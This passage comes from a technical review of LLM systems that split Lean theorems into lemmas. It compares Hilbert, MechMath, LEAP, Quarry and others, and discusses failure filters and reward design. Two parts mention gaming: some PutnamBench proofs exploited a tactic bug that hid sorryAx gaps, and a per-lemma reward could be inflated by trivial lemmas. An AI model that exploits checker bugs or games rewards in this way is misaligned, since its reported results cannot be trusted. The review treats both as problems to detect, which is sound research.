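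**Revising the sketch.** Delta Prover uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a specialised prover, to write the informal plan, the sketch and the proofs. The system first tries to prove the theorem directly, giving the model Lean's error messages and relevant library theorems after each failure. If this does not work, the model writes a sketch and the system repeats this process for each lemma. If any lemmas remain unproved, the system lists them for the model and asks for a new sketch. The model can then split a hard lemma into smaller ones or try a different approach to the proof.

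Zhou and colleagues also built a small language on top of Lean for writing these sketches. It extracts each lemma as a formal statement, records its proof and inserts it into the final Lean proof automatically.

Delta Prover's 95.9% is far above the 49.1% that the same model reached with 16,384 independent attempts. But Delta Prover also has repair and library search, so the gap does not measure the effect of decomposition alone. In a separate test with 1,024 calls per problem and no decomposition, accuracy generally rose as Zhou and colleagues spent more of the calls on repairs instead of fresh starts.

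Zhou and colleagues tested decomposition itself on only one problem, the first from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Repair alone failed after 1,024 calls. The full system split the problem into 83 lemmas and solved them with about four calls each, or roughly 332 in total. One problem cannot show how often splitting helps, and they chose this one because earlier provers had failed on it.

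Hilbert divides the work between a general reasoning model and a specialised prover because the two have different weaknesses. General models are good at informal mathematics but make many mistakes in long Lean proofs. Specialised provers write better Lean but are poor at using theorems they are shown and at correcting their own errors.

Varambally and colleagues found that the choice of reasoner affected the miniF2F score more than the choice of prover. Their system scored 99.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover. Replacing the Goedel prover with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover lowered the score to 98.4%. Keeping the Goedel prover but replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 94.7% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 90.8% with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

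The difference was much larger on PutnamBench. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 88 with GPT-OSS-120B. The Goedel prover alone, with self-correction, had solved 86 of 644, so the scaffold added almost nothing on these problems when the reasoner was weak. However, the reasoner also judges lemmas and writes some of the proofs, so its lemmas may not explain the whole difference.

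The baseline also affects how large Hilbert's gains look. Varambally and colleagues compare Hilbert's 90.8% with GPT-OSS-120B to the Goedel prover's 74.6% after four attempts, a gain of 16.2 points. But the same prover alone reaches 92.2% with 8,192 attempts, which is better than Hilbert did with GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hilbert beat that 92.2% by 7 points.

More levels of splitting raised the score, but most of the gain came within the first two. Four direct attempts scored about 75%, while the full system reached 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. When Varambally and colleagues stopped the reasoner from writing short proofs, the system needed more levels to reach a similar score. Each extra level also allows more model calls, so this test does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of more computation.

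Searching Mathlib added 1.3 points, or about three problems. With the Goedel prover, it also cut the average number of reasoner calls from 862 to 548 on problems that needed splitting. With the DeepSeek prover, reasoner calls hardly changed, but prover calls fell from 290 to 205.

**Extracting lemmas from the syntax tree.** In Hilbert, a language model rewrites each lemma as a separate theorem and can make mistakes. Gödel's Poetry uses ordinary code to extract the lemmas. Davis extended a Lean server so that it returns the syntax tree of a sketch, a structured record of how Lean parsed it. A program searches the tree for every `have` statement whose proof is `sorry` and builds a theorem from each one, using the types that Lean recorded. Once the theorems are proved, the program replaces each `sorry` with the corresponding proof.

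The two projects disagree about which method is better, though Davis did not compare them. Varambally and colleagues found that prompting a model was more reliable than parsing the source code or reading Lean's record of the proof state. Prompting also let them remove irrelevant assumptions.

If six corrections fail to produce a valid sketch, or the tree of lemmas grows more than 20 levels deep, Gödel's Poetry backtracks to an earlier statement and splits it differently. The reported 90.4% is the Goedel prover's own score with self-correction but without decomposition. Davis writes that the version with decomposition improves on it significantly but "has yet to be fully benchmarked".

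**Choosing lemmas from errors.** MechMath chooses its lemmas after drafting a full formal proof, while the other systems choose theirs before. It first writes an informal proof, which must pass three independent checks using a second prompt. It then writes a complete Lean proof and tries to repair it for several rounds. If errors remain, a tool called the Sorrifier replaces the faulty parts with `sorry`, and these gaps become the lemmas.

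The Sorrifier removes one error at a time, starting with the innermost. If the error is inside the proof of a `have` statement, the tool replaces only that proof with `sorry`. Otherwise it cuts the proof off at the faulty line and closes the remaining goal with `sorry`. It reruns Lean after each change, because one mistake can cause many later error messages and deleting every reported line would throw away correct work.

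*MechMath* compares this method with two simpler ones on the first four problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, using the same model and up to 128 calls per problem. Starting over after each failure solved none of the four, repeatedly repairing the full proof solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On the third problem, MechMath used more calls than repair (69 versus 42) but cost less ($11.60 versus $16.30). On the fourth, it cost $19.90 versus $55.70 for repair. The savings probably come from shorter prompts, since each call contains one lemma instead of a long proof and its error messages.

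This comparison is fairer to direct proving than most, because the baseline can repair its proofs and has the same limit on calls. But it covers only four problems, and decomposition solved one more than the baseline.

In the 2025 competition, the basic version of MechMath solved 9 of 12 problems at about $10 each. A version with library search and extra advice on errors solved 11, at about $18.50 each. Hilbert solved one when rerun with the same Gemini 3.1 Pro as its reasoner. MechMath also matched Hilbert's published miniF2F score with far fewer calls, but Hilbert had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for that score.

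The informal proof was important for MechMath too. Without it, the system failed on the second Putnam problem, and its proof of the fourth grew from 10 lemmas to 44. On the easiest problem, leaving out the informal proof saved a little money.

### When to split and when to start again

All four systems and Prover Agent try a direct proof before splitting a theorem, since splitting an easy one wastes attempts. The developers chose fixed limits on direct proving, which vary widely. Hilbert makes 4 attempts, while Gödel's Poetry makes up to 32 passes with corrections.

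If the reasoner tries to write a short proof of a lemma and the failed proof is longer than 30 lines, Hilbert stops trying and splits the lemma instead. Varambally and colleagues treat this length as a sign that the lemma is still too hard to prove in one piece, but they do not report results for other limits.

The stopping rule of Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, described earlier, uses a prediction instead of fixed limits to determine when to give up on a breakdown into lemmas. It doesn't determine whether to split, because their system always starts by splitting.

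The predictor cut costs by 28.2%, while a version given the true chance of proving each target cut them by 71.9%, so most of the possible saving is still unrealized. A predictor that only counted failed attempts saved 13.4%, which shows that the content of the failures carries useful information. When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues switched to a larger prover and stronger decomposition models, the original predictor still saved 15.2% without retraining and 20.0% after retraining.

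The study also compared splitting with generating whole proofs at equal computation, which few other studies do. Both methods used Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the prover, and a general model with 20 billion parameters proposed the lemmas for splitting. Across the budgets tested, the average share of problems solved was 91.7% higher with splitting. At the largest budgets, splitting solved 45 of the 85 problems, while the prover alone solved 23 with 256 attempts.

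This is good evidence that prompted decomposition can help a weak prover more than the extra computation alone would. But the second model also supplied informal proofs, which may account for part of the gain. The larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the prover, writing whole proofs, did slightly better than the split system with the same amount of computation, though the test favoured it because it had reportedly solved all 85 problems before.

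None of these studies tests a system that learns when to split. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest adding repair, further splitting and switching to a stronger model as options for their predictor, but did not try this, because of the cost.

### Reusing lemmas across theorems

The systems described so far discard their lemmas after finishing a theorem, whereas a mathematician would keep the useful ones. A system that stores proved lemmas and shows them to the model on later problems could improve with experience without changing the model's weights.

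*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early attempt in Isabelle, built on ChatGPT. One group of processes proves theorems in the style of Draft, Sketch, and Prove, with lemmas from the library in the prompt. A second group expands the library by proving lemmas that the first group requested and rewriting old lemmas in more general forms. The library grew to more than 22,000 lemmas. The system solved 50.0% of the miniF2F test problems with human-written drafts and 45.5% with model-written drafts, the same as Zhao, Li and Kong's system.

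To test the library, the developers compared the system with and without it, giving each version 50 attempts per problem on the validation set. The score was 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it. However, removing the library also removed the processes that worked on it, so the version without it used much less computation.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models and found no lemma that it had used in more than one proof. In the largest run, with GPT-4o-mini, the prompts behind 189 successful proofs contained 583 different library lemmas. The model copied a lemma into 13 of the proofs, but never the same lemma into two.

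They also found that one LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as an attempt with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, and about 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. With the stronger models, LEGO-Prover did better than Draft, Sketch, and Prove when both had the same number of attempts, but this advantage disappeared at equal cost. With GPT-4o-mini on the full test set, LEGO-Prover scored 17.5% and Draft, Sketch, and Prove scored 35.9%.

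Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *DreamProver* by keeping the library small and general. Their system learns a separate library for each area of mathematics, usually from 100 training problems, over five cycles of "wake" and "sleep" stages. In the wake stage, it tries to prove the training problems and collects the lemmas that come up in those attempts. In the sleep stage, it groups similar lemmas, asks a model for a more general lemma to cover each group, and keeps the ones it can prove. It also deletes lemmas it rarely uses, so the library stays below 100 lemmas and fits in the prompt.

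DreamProver solved 104 of 154 test inequalities with GPT-5.3-Codex, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and Hilbert solved 89 with the same model. Without a library, DreamProver solved 55. A variant with a large library and search, similar to LEGO-Prover's, solved 61, and a variant that built its library in a single pass solved 76. All the variants used the same model, so these results suggest that repeated pruning and generalising made the library useful.

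DreamProver also used 48% fewer output tokens per test problem than Hilbert, on average across three areas of mathematics. A full comparison would also have to include the computation used to build the library, which matters less the more theorems a user wants to prove in the same area.

The evidence for reuse is strongest for inequalities, where the test proofs used 35 of the 41 library lemmas a total of 93 times. In number theory, the proofs used 29 lemmas a total of 37 times, so at most 8 appeared more than once. In combinatorics, they used 19 lemmas 23 times, so at most 4 appeared more than once. These lemmas did carry over from training problems to new ones, a kind of transfer that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had not seen in LEGO-Prover, but most helped with only one test theorem.

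Gains of this size are also possible without a library. Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver solved 25 of 40 number theory problems from the ProverBench benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Hilbert solved 16. MechMath solved 24 with the same model and no library.

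## How prompted decompositions fail and are filtered

A prompted model can propose lemmas that are false, useless or too hard to prove. Lean rejects some bad decompositions immediately, but others pass its checks and can use up the system's whole budget. Developers add filters that search for counterexamples, have a second model review the lemmas, or estimate how hard each lemma is.

### Which failures Lean detects

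A decomposition of the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n can fail in four main ways:

- **The assembly proof does not check.** Lean rejects the sketch, as it would if the only lemma were that 2 divides n³ − n.
- **A lemma is false.** Lean accepts the sketch that uses "4 divides n³ − n" in place of "2 divides n³ − n", although this lemma is false at n = 2.
- **A lemma restates the theorem.** The lemma "n³ and n leave the same remainder on division by 6" is the theorem in other words. Lean accepts the sketch, but the prover still has all the work to do.
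- **A lemma is true but too hard.** The decomposer might propose Fermat's little theorem, by which every prime p divides nᵖ − n. Taking p = 3 shows that 3 divides n³ − n. Taking p = 2 shows that 2 divides n² − n, and therefore also (n + 1)(n² − n), which equals n³ − n. The sketch is sound, but a prover that does not find Fermat's theorem in Mathlib now has a harder problem than before.

| Failure | Does Lean detect it? | Usual remedies |
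|---|---|---|
| Assembly proof does not check | Yes, when it checks the sketch | Send the error message back to the decomposer |
| False lemma | Only when given a counterexample or a disproof | Random search for counterexamples, attempts to disprove the lemma |
| Restated theorem | No | Comparison with earlier goals, review by a second model |
| Lemma too hard | No | Estimates of difficulty, further splitting, a new sketch |

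*SeQLean* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying database queries, points out that many failed proof attempts do not show whether a lemma is false or just too hard. The difference matters because more attempts can succeed only if the lemma is true.

*MechMath* distinguishes two causes of false lemmas. The model may extract a lemma incorrectly from the proof, for example by dropping an assumption, or the proof itself may take a flawed approach. Extracting the lemma again can fix the first problem, but the second requires a new proof.

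Davis uses separate prompts for different failures. If a sketch does not compile, the prompt includes the location of the error and a request to correct it. If the sketch compiles but its lemmas are too hard, the prompt includes library theorems from a fresh search and a request for a completely different strategy, such as a direct argument instead of induction.

### How often single proposals fail

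*TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) gives detailed counts for Gemini 3 Flash, Google's fast general-purpose model, tested in December 2025. The pipeline translated 2,000 problems from ordinary language into Lean and tried to prove each one directly with the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover. If the direct attempt failed, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sketch and could correct it once.

Judging from the published figures, about 1,390 theorems reached the sketching stage. The model produced a sketch that compiled for 575 of them (41%), but only about 55 of those sketches led to a complete proof. That is about 1 in 10 of the compiled sketches, or 1 in 25 of all theorems that reached this stage.

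These rates probably make the model look worse than it is. Direct proving had already failed on these theorems, and the budget for each lemma was small. Some of the theorems may also have been false because of translation errors. For example, one translation subtracted natural numbers, where Lean replaces any negative result with zero.

The sketches had about ten lemmas each, and the pipeline abandoned a sketch as soon as one lemma failed. It proved 1,533 of the 1,729 lemmas it did not skip, or 89%. At that rate, a sketch with ten independent lemmas would succeed only about 30% of the time. The actual success rate was closer to 10%. The reported counts do not fully explain this gap, since they include only 196 failed lemmas for about 520 failed sketches.

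*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics in Lean, classifies the causes of failed proofs. Poor decomposition or loss of control over a long proof contributed to 71.5% of failures by language models with 32 attempts per problem. The share was similar for two agent systems: 39 of 57 failures for M2F and 52 of 75 for Harmonic's Aristotle. A failure could have several causes, and this category also includes cases where a model lost control of a long proof without proposing any lemmas. The figures show that long proofs remain difficult, but they don't measure how often a proposed decomposition is bad.

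### Counterexamples and disproofs

Testing lemmas on examples often takes less compute than any other way of finding false ones. Lean's Plausible library does this by generating random values and checking whether the statement holds for them. For example, the lemma "4 divides n³ − n" fails whenever n leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, as a quarter of all integers do. A test on ten random integers would miss the error about 6% of the time, and a test on a hundred would almost never miss it.

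Plausible needs a way to generate the objects in the statement and a way to compute whether the statement holds for them. It works well for integers, lists and many programs, but not for most statements about objects such as arbitrary continuous functions. *SeQLean* extends the method to database queries. Its tool generates many small databases, looks for one on which two supposedly equivalent queries give different results, and shrinks that database to a minimal example. A language model can also suggest a counterexample, which Lean checks, so the user does not have to trust the model.

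Isabelle has similar tools. QuickCheck tests random values, while Nitpick searches systematically for small finite counterexamples. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a step-by-step prover that uses both. On one theorem about seL4, an operating-system kernel, the model proposed 8,445 proof steps. Filtering removed the 44.2% that led to duplicate proof states, then the 52.3% of the remaining states that had counterexamples, which left about 2,250 steps to explore. These figures come from a single theorem and cover proof states rather than proposed lemmas. For lemmas, Li and colleagues report that their system, which uses a trained decomposer, discarded between 32% and 46% of its runs because of random testing.

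If random testing finds nothing, the prover can try to prove that the lemma is false. For the lemma about divisibility by 4, the disproof is short:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℤ, 4 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2
  norm_num at h2
```

The proof assumes the lemma, applies it to n = 2, and uses `norm_num` to show that 4 does not divide 6. A disproof that Lean accepts is conclusive, but finding one can be as hard as proving a theorem.

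For this reason, *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding method, in which the model can report that a lemma is false and explain why in ordinary language. The system then permanently stops trying to prove the lemma and passes the explanation to later attempts at the parent theorem. A mistaken report can make the system abandon a good sketch, but it cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted, because Lean still checks the final proof.

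### Review by a second model

Counterexamples cannot rule out a lemma that is true but useless. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for such lemmas. The system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro without a specialised prover. Like Delta Prover, it first tries a direct proof with repair and, if that fails, turns to an informal plan and a Lean sketch.

Lean checks the sketch first. A reviewer model then judges whether the lemmas are relevant, make the problem easier, and offer a plausible route to a proof. If the reviewer rejects the sketch, LEAP goes back and tries another plan.

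LEAP keeps all its goals and sketches in a graph. A goal can have several alternative sketches, and LEAP proves the goal by proving every lemma in any one of them. If two sketches use the same lemma, LEAP proves it only once. The model can also add lemmas that the current sketch does not need but that may help later. LEAP solved 42 of 60 olympiad-style problems, compared with 34 when it could not share lemmas between branches.

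Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 7 of these 60 problems, with 128 whole-proof attempts on each. Part of LEAP's advantage comes from repairing proofs. On the 30 easier problems, Gemini solved 6 with 128 separate attempts at each, but 11 with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. The full LEAP system solved 25 of the 30.

LEAP also proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in at most two runs per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved none of them in 128 attempts at each, and Hilbert solved four when Kung and colleagues gave it the same Gemini model and two runs of up to seven days. Two other agent systems had already solved all 12, but LEAP's reported total running time was shorter, at about 14 hours compared with 45 and 65. LEAP has proved research-level results too, including nine problems posed by Paul Erdős that another AI system had already solved.

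To test the reviewer, Kung and colleagues removed it and ran LEAP on Problem A5, which had taken LEAP the longest. LEAP had solved the problem in two runs with the reviewer but failed in all eight runs without it.

In one failed run, the goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The model unfolded the definitions to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back and proposed a lemma identical to the original goal except for its name. Lean accepted each step. The system counted the copy as progress and repeated the loop until its budget ran out.

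This test covers only one problem, and chance could explain part of the result. If each run had a 20% chance of success with or without the reviewer, eight failures in a row would happen about 17% of the time. A simple program that compares each new lemma with all earlier goals could also have caught this copy. A reviewer model is more useful for disguised restatements, such as the n³ − n theorem rephrased in terms of remainders.

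Some systems review the plan before writing any Lean. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts a model to assess whether each step of an informal proof is sound and how hard it will be to prove in Lean. The prompt defines difficulty by the Lean code required, not by mathematical elegance, because steps that look obvious on paper can take many lines.

### How well models judge lemmas

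A model that reviews lemmas can also make mistakes. *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was given a statement and a lemma, and had to decide whether the lemma's conditions held and whether its conclusion would help. Without extra training, the models judged 32% to 78% of cases correctly, depending on the model and the dataset, even with a majority vote over seven answers.

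Xu and colleagues also made small changes to statements so that a lemma no longer applied. Accuracy on these cases ranged from 24% to 89%. High scores are hard to interpret because a model that rejected every lemma would apparently score 100%.

The RULES training method uses GRPO and has the model judge a lemma's conditions and usefulness in separate parts of the answer. If the conditions part is right but the final verdict is wrong, training penalises only the usefulness part. RULES raised accuracy to between 76% and 94% on the ordinary tests and between 47% and 91% on the altered statements. It made little consistent difference when the models had to solve whole problems.

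The altered statements were essential training data. When Xu and colleagues left them out, one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fell from 72% before training to 19% afterward on altered statements, while scoring between 82% and 94% on the ordinary tests. A reviewer that does well on typical lemmas can therefore still approve most inapplicable ones. These models are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not show how often LEAP's reviewer is wrong.

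In a Lean sketch, the assembly proof protects against some of these mistakes. For example, a model cannot apply `IsCoprime.mul_dvd` to 2 and 4, because Lean would reject any proof that they are coprime. But Lean cannot check a reviewer's opinion that a lemma will be useful.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how a critic model's scores affect proof search. Their decomposer proposes the next step of a proof in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. The critic scores the step from 0 to 100 five times, and the system averages the scores. The prover then writes complete Lean proofs based on the steps so far. The reward for a step is the average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, plus the share of these proofs that Lean accepts.

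The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more time on branches that have done well. At each point it follows the step with the highest value of

average reward + √2 × √(ln(visits to the parent step) / visits to this step).

The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. The same model played all three roles in the main tests, which gave these scores on miniF2F with 32 proof attempts per problem:

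| Method | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, no decomposition | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| Search guided by the critic alone | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| Search guided by the critic and Lean | 84.2% | 77.1% |

The search did slightly worse than whole-proof sampling when it was guided only by the critic, and did better only when it also used Lean's checks of complete proofs. With the Goedel model as prover and decomposer, a DeepSeek critic raised the score from 84.2% to 86.1%, while a Kimina critic lowered it to 82.7%. Replacing the Goedel decomposer with either of the other models lowered the score.

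On PutnamBench, the search raised the Goedel model's total from 18 to 26 of 659 problems, with 32 attempts each. The DeepSeek model's total rose from 9 to 16 after invalid proofs were excluded. Its initial totals were 13 and 27, but Bodla and Yang listed the axioms behind each proof and found that 4 of the 13 and 11 of the 27 depended on `sorryAx`. These proofs exploited a bug that let the `apply?` tactic leave a gap without printing the word `sorry`, so a text search missed it. A system that samples and selects many proofs needs this axiom check, or it may select proofs that exploit a bug.

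### Lemmas that are too hard for the prover

Even a good decomposition fails if the prover cannot prove one of its lemmas. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often provers fail on lemmas that are known to be provable. It turned individual steps of human-written Lean proofs in optimisation and probability theory into 4,937 separate theorems. A custom tactic recorded the proof state before and after each step, so every theorem came with a proof.

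The best prover tested, a 7-billion-parameter model named STP, proved 27.0% of these theorems in one attempt and 63.2% in 32. If a sketch had five independent lemmas of this kind, STP would prove all five about 10% of the time with 32 attempts at each. Most of the theorems (3,924) had one-line proofs in the original source. With 128 attempts, STP proved 55.5% of the theorems with three-line proofs and 33.4% of those with five-line proofs.

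DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 62.1% in 32 attempts when it wrote Lean directly, but only 39.5% when it reasoned in ordinary language first. A combination of six standard Lean tactics proved 48.7% without any language model, more than any of the provers managed in a single attempt. A system can therefore save computation by trying such tactics on each lemma first, as Draft, Sketch, and Prove does in Isabelle.

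Provers also did better when the prompt included the library theorems they needed. On problems that needed such theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning improved from 58.4% to 71.9%. Whether a lemma is too hard depends on the prover and its prompt as well as on the mathematics. These were small provers working on specialised topics, and newer systems would probably do better.

Quarry, a system for the Rocq proof assistant, tries to predict which lemmas will be too hard before it works on them. In *Planning to Hammer*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) built it around CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer. If CoqHammer cannot prove a theorem, GPT-5.2 proposes up to eight decompositions. Rocq checks each assembly proof with the lemmas assumed, and the system discards any decomposition in which a lemma is identical to the goal. This last check would not catch LEAP's loop, where the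 copy of the goal appeared two levels down.

Quarry then predicts the difficulty of each lemma as a weighted sum of 28 simple features, such as the length of the goal, the number of assumptions and the number of logical connectives. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by comparing successful and failed decompositions of 200 theorems from other projects. A decomposition's score is the predicted difficulty of its hardest lemma, since one unproved lemma makes the whole attempt fail.

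In one example about the maximum degree of a graph, the four lemmas of the best decomposition had predicted difficulties of 0.12, 0.38, 0.51 and 0.34, so its score was 0.51, the highest of the four. Quarry chose it over an alternative with a score of 0.89. By default, the system works only on the decomposition with the lowest score and does not try another if that one fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested Quarry on 258 theorems with a limit of ten minutes each:

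| Version | Theorems proved, of 258 |
|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 41 |
| One proposed decomposition per goal | 77 |
| Up to eight proposals, no ranking | 107 |
| Up to eight proposals, ranked by difficulty | 116 |

Sampling more proposals and keeping those that passed Rocq's check led to 30 more proved theorems, while ranking the proposals added only 9. The main comparisons are single runs. Repeated runs with a different model had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 percentage points on each of the three test sets, where ranking had gained 3 or 4 points. The benefit of ranking is therefore plausible but small.

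Ranking by the average difficulty of the lemmas instead of the maximum removed the benefit, because several easy lemmas can offset a hard one in the average. Ranking with features taken only from a lemma's text did worse than no ranking on two of the three test sets. The prediction worked better when Quarry first moved the lemma's assumptions into the proof state, where they would be available to CoqHammer.

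Jain and colleagues use a language model for the same purpose, asking it to estimate which of seven price ranges, in dollars of computation, each open lemma falls into. If the estimated total for a sketch's lemmas is more than the cost of a fresh attempt at the theorem, the system can reject the sketch before working on any of them. They also found that their model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split even simple problems too much, so the system must prove any lemma with a low estimated price directly rather than split it further.

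### Why systems can still score highly

Hilbert and Delta Prover could reach their high miniF2F scores even if most single proposals failed, because both systems can replace a failed sketch. If 1 sketch in 25 leads to a proof, as in Tao and Xu's experiment, 50 independent sketches would give about an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated sketches for the same theorem often share a mistake, so the real chance would be lower.

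Filtering sketches matters more as provers improve. By the earlier calculation for five lemmas, 1 usable sketch in 25 is easily enough if the prover's success rate is 20% per lemma. At 40%, neither that rate nor the 1 in 10 for compiled sketches would be enough unless the system rejected bad sketches early.

Jain and colleagues tested whether a system with retries and filters is still worthwhile at equal cost. They compared LEVER with an agent that works on the whole proof in one long conversation and repairs it using Lean's error messages. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80 PutnamBench problems of intermediate difficulty, with a limit of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 77 at an average cost of $0.95, and the agent solved 64 at $1.44. These costs assume that both systems get the same discount for repeated prompt text. At the prices actually paid, the agent solved 69, and LEVER was 16% cheaper.

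This is stronger evidence for prompted decomposition than most earlier comparisons, because the baseline could repair its proofs and had the same budget. But the filters may have contributed little. Jain and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter prompts, since LEVER worked on each lemma separately and processed less than half as much input text. They say cases where rejecting a decomposition led to a cheaper proof were rare.

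## Why a decomposition is hard to reward

The filters described so far discard bad decompositions after a model has proposed them. Reinforcement learning could instead train the decomposer to propose better ones, but it needs a reward for each decomposition. The obvious reward is the probability that the prover can complete the decomposition. This probability takes a lot of computation to estimate, is close to zero on hard theorems, and changes as the prover improves. Rewards that take less computation avoid some of these problems, but a model can often earn them without proposing useful lemmas.

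### The value of a decomposition

Let d be a decomposition of a theorem T into lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ, and let V(L) be the chance that the current prover proves L within a fixed budget. If the lemmas succeed or fail independently, the value of the decomposition is

value(d) = c(d) × V(L₁) × V(L₂) × … × V(Lₖ),

where c(d) is 1 if Lean accepts the assembly proof and 0 otherwise. In other words, c(d) records whether d is locally correct, and the product is the chance that the prover makes it globally correct. The training problem is to adjust the decomposer so that the decompositions it samples have the highest possible average value over the training theorems.

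A false lemma has V = 0, so it makes the decomposition's value zero. If one lemma restates the theorem, the value is at most V(T), the chance of proving the theorem directly.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) uses the same product to guide a step-by-step prover. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the goal's value is the product of the subgoals' values. The method assumes "for simplicity" that the subgoals are independent, although lemmas that depend on the same idea can succeed or fail together.

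*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a different rule for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning. The system receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into independent subgoals, its score is the lowest of their scores, not the sum. If the subgoals take 3 and 10 tactics, the score is −10, not −13. Adding easy subgoals therefore cannot raise the score.

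### Proving every lemma or proving many

Suppose a prover has a 5% chance of proving a theorem directly, and the decomposer proposes three sketches whose assembly proofs all check. Sketch C consists of a restatement of the theorem and three trivial lemmas, such as 0 = 0.

| Sketch | V of each lemma | Chance of proving all | Expected number proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
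| C | 0.05, 1, 1, 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Sketch B is better than sketch A for proving the theorem, because the prover completes it 16% of the time, compared with 9% for A. A reward for each proved lemma would favour A, since its easy lemma almost always earns a point, even when the prover can't prove the hard lemma and the theorem is left without a proof.

The same reward would be highest for C, although C does not help the prover. Each extra trivial lemma adds a point. Rewarding the share of lemmas proved does not solve this, because the expected share is 76% for C, 50% for A and 40% for B. With ten trivial lemmas instead of three, C's share would be 91%.

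The ranking of A and B also depends on the budget. If the prover gets two independent attempts at each lemma, the expected number proved is 1.18 for A and 1.28 for B, so both measures favour B. A reward that works with a large budget can therefore favour the worse decomposition if developers reduce the budget to save computation.

### Whether the lemma or the prover is at fault

A lemma that the prover fails to prove may be false or just too hard. The reward is zero either way, but training should teach the decomposer to stop proposing the false lemma and the prover to prove the true one. A decomposer that is penalised in both cases may learn to avoid hard lemmas that a slightly better prover could prove.

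A few failed proof attempts are only weak evidence that a lemma is false. Suppose one lemma in five is false, and the prover proves each true lemma in 20% of attempts. One failure raises the chance that a lemma is false from 20% to only 24%, and eight failures raise it to 60%.

A prover can also succeed without using its plan. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) propose training a Lean prover to write plans in ordinary language. The model sees a theorem with a known proof and writes several plans, then attempts the theorem repeatedly with each plan while the proof is hidden. A plan scores higher when a larger share of attempts succeed and when the resulting proofs are shorter. Simon and colleagues have not yet tested the method, and they warn that a high score does not show that the plan helped, because the model might learn to ignore plans and work from the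 theorem alone.

Some evidence of this comes from ordinary mathematics. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to split questions into subproblems and then answer them. After training, the model went through the subproblems by name in 42.6% of its solutions, down from 72.1%, while its average accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. When the reward required the model to address each subproblem explicitly, accuracy reached only 45.2%. The model may have used the subproblems without naming them, but a correct answer did not prove that it had followed the split.

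A Lean sketch gives more information because software can check which lemmas the assembly proof uses. But this check does not show whether the lemmas made the theorem easier to prove.

### The cost of measuring the value

A developer can estimate the value of a sketch only by running the prover on its lemmas, usually many times. At every training step, Liang and colleagues sampled four splits of each question and eight solutions for each split, for a total of 32 solutions per question. In Lean, trying each lemma eight times would take 160 proof attempts for one theorem with four sketches of five lemmas each.

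Even eight attempts per sketch give a noisy estimate. If the prover tries to complete sketches A and B eight times each, B scores higher only 51% of the time, they tie 29% of the time, and A scores higher 20% of the time. Each sketch would need about 180 attempts for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Training can average out some of this noise over many theorems, but it then needs more theorems to achieve the same improvement.

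A learned critic can reduce the compute needed for scoring by predicting V from the statement of a goal. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* trains its critic on earlier searches, with a target of 1 for solved goals, 0 for goals from which every sampled tactic failed, and the search's estimate for all others. However, the problem of blame returns, because a true goal also gets a zero if the prover is too weak to find a tactic that works.

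### Why hard theorems give so little reward

If every sketch has five lemmas with V = 0.2 each, a group of 32 sketches leads to a complete proof only about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of groups, every reward is zero, so GRPO has no training signal.

More typical sketches can have the same problem. In Tao and Xu's experiment, about 1 in 25 of the theorems that reached the sketching stage ended with a complete proof. If every sketch had that chance of success, a group of eight would contain no success 72% of the time. The theorems where a better decomposer would help most therefore provide the least training signal.

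Liang and colleagues' reward also gives no signal about which split came closest when all four splits of a question fail. It counts a split as unhelpful if all eight of its solutions are wrong while another split of the same question led to a correct one.

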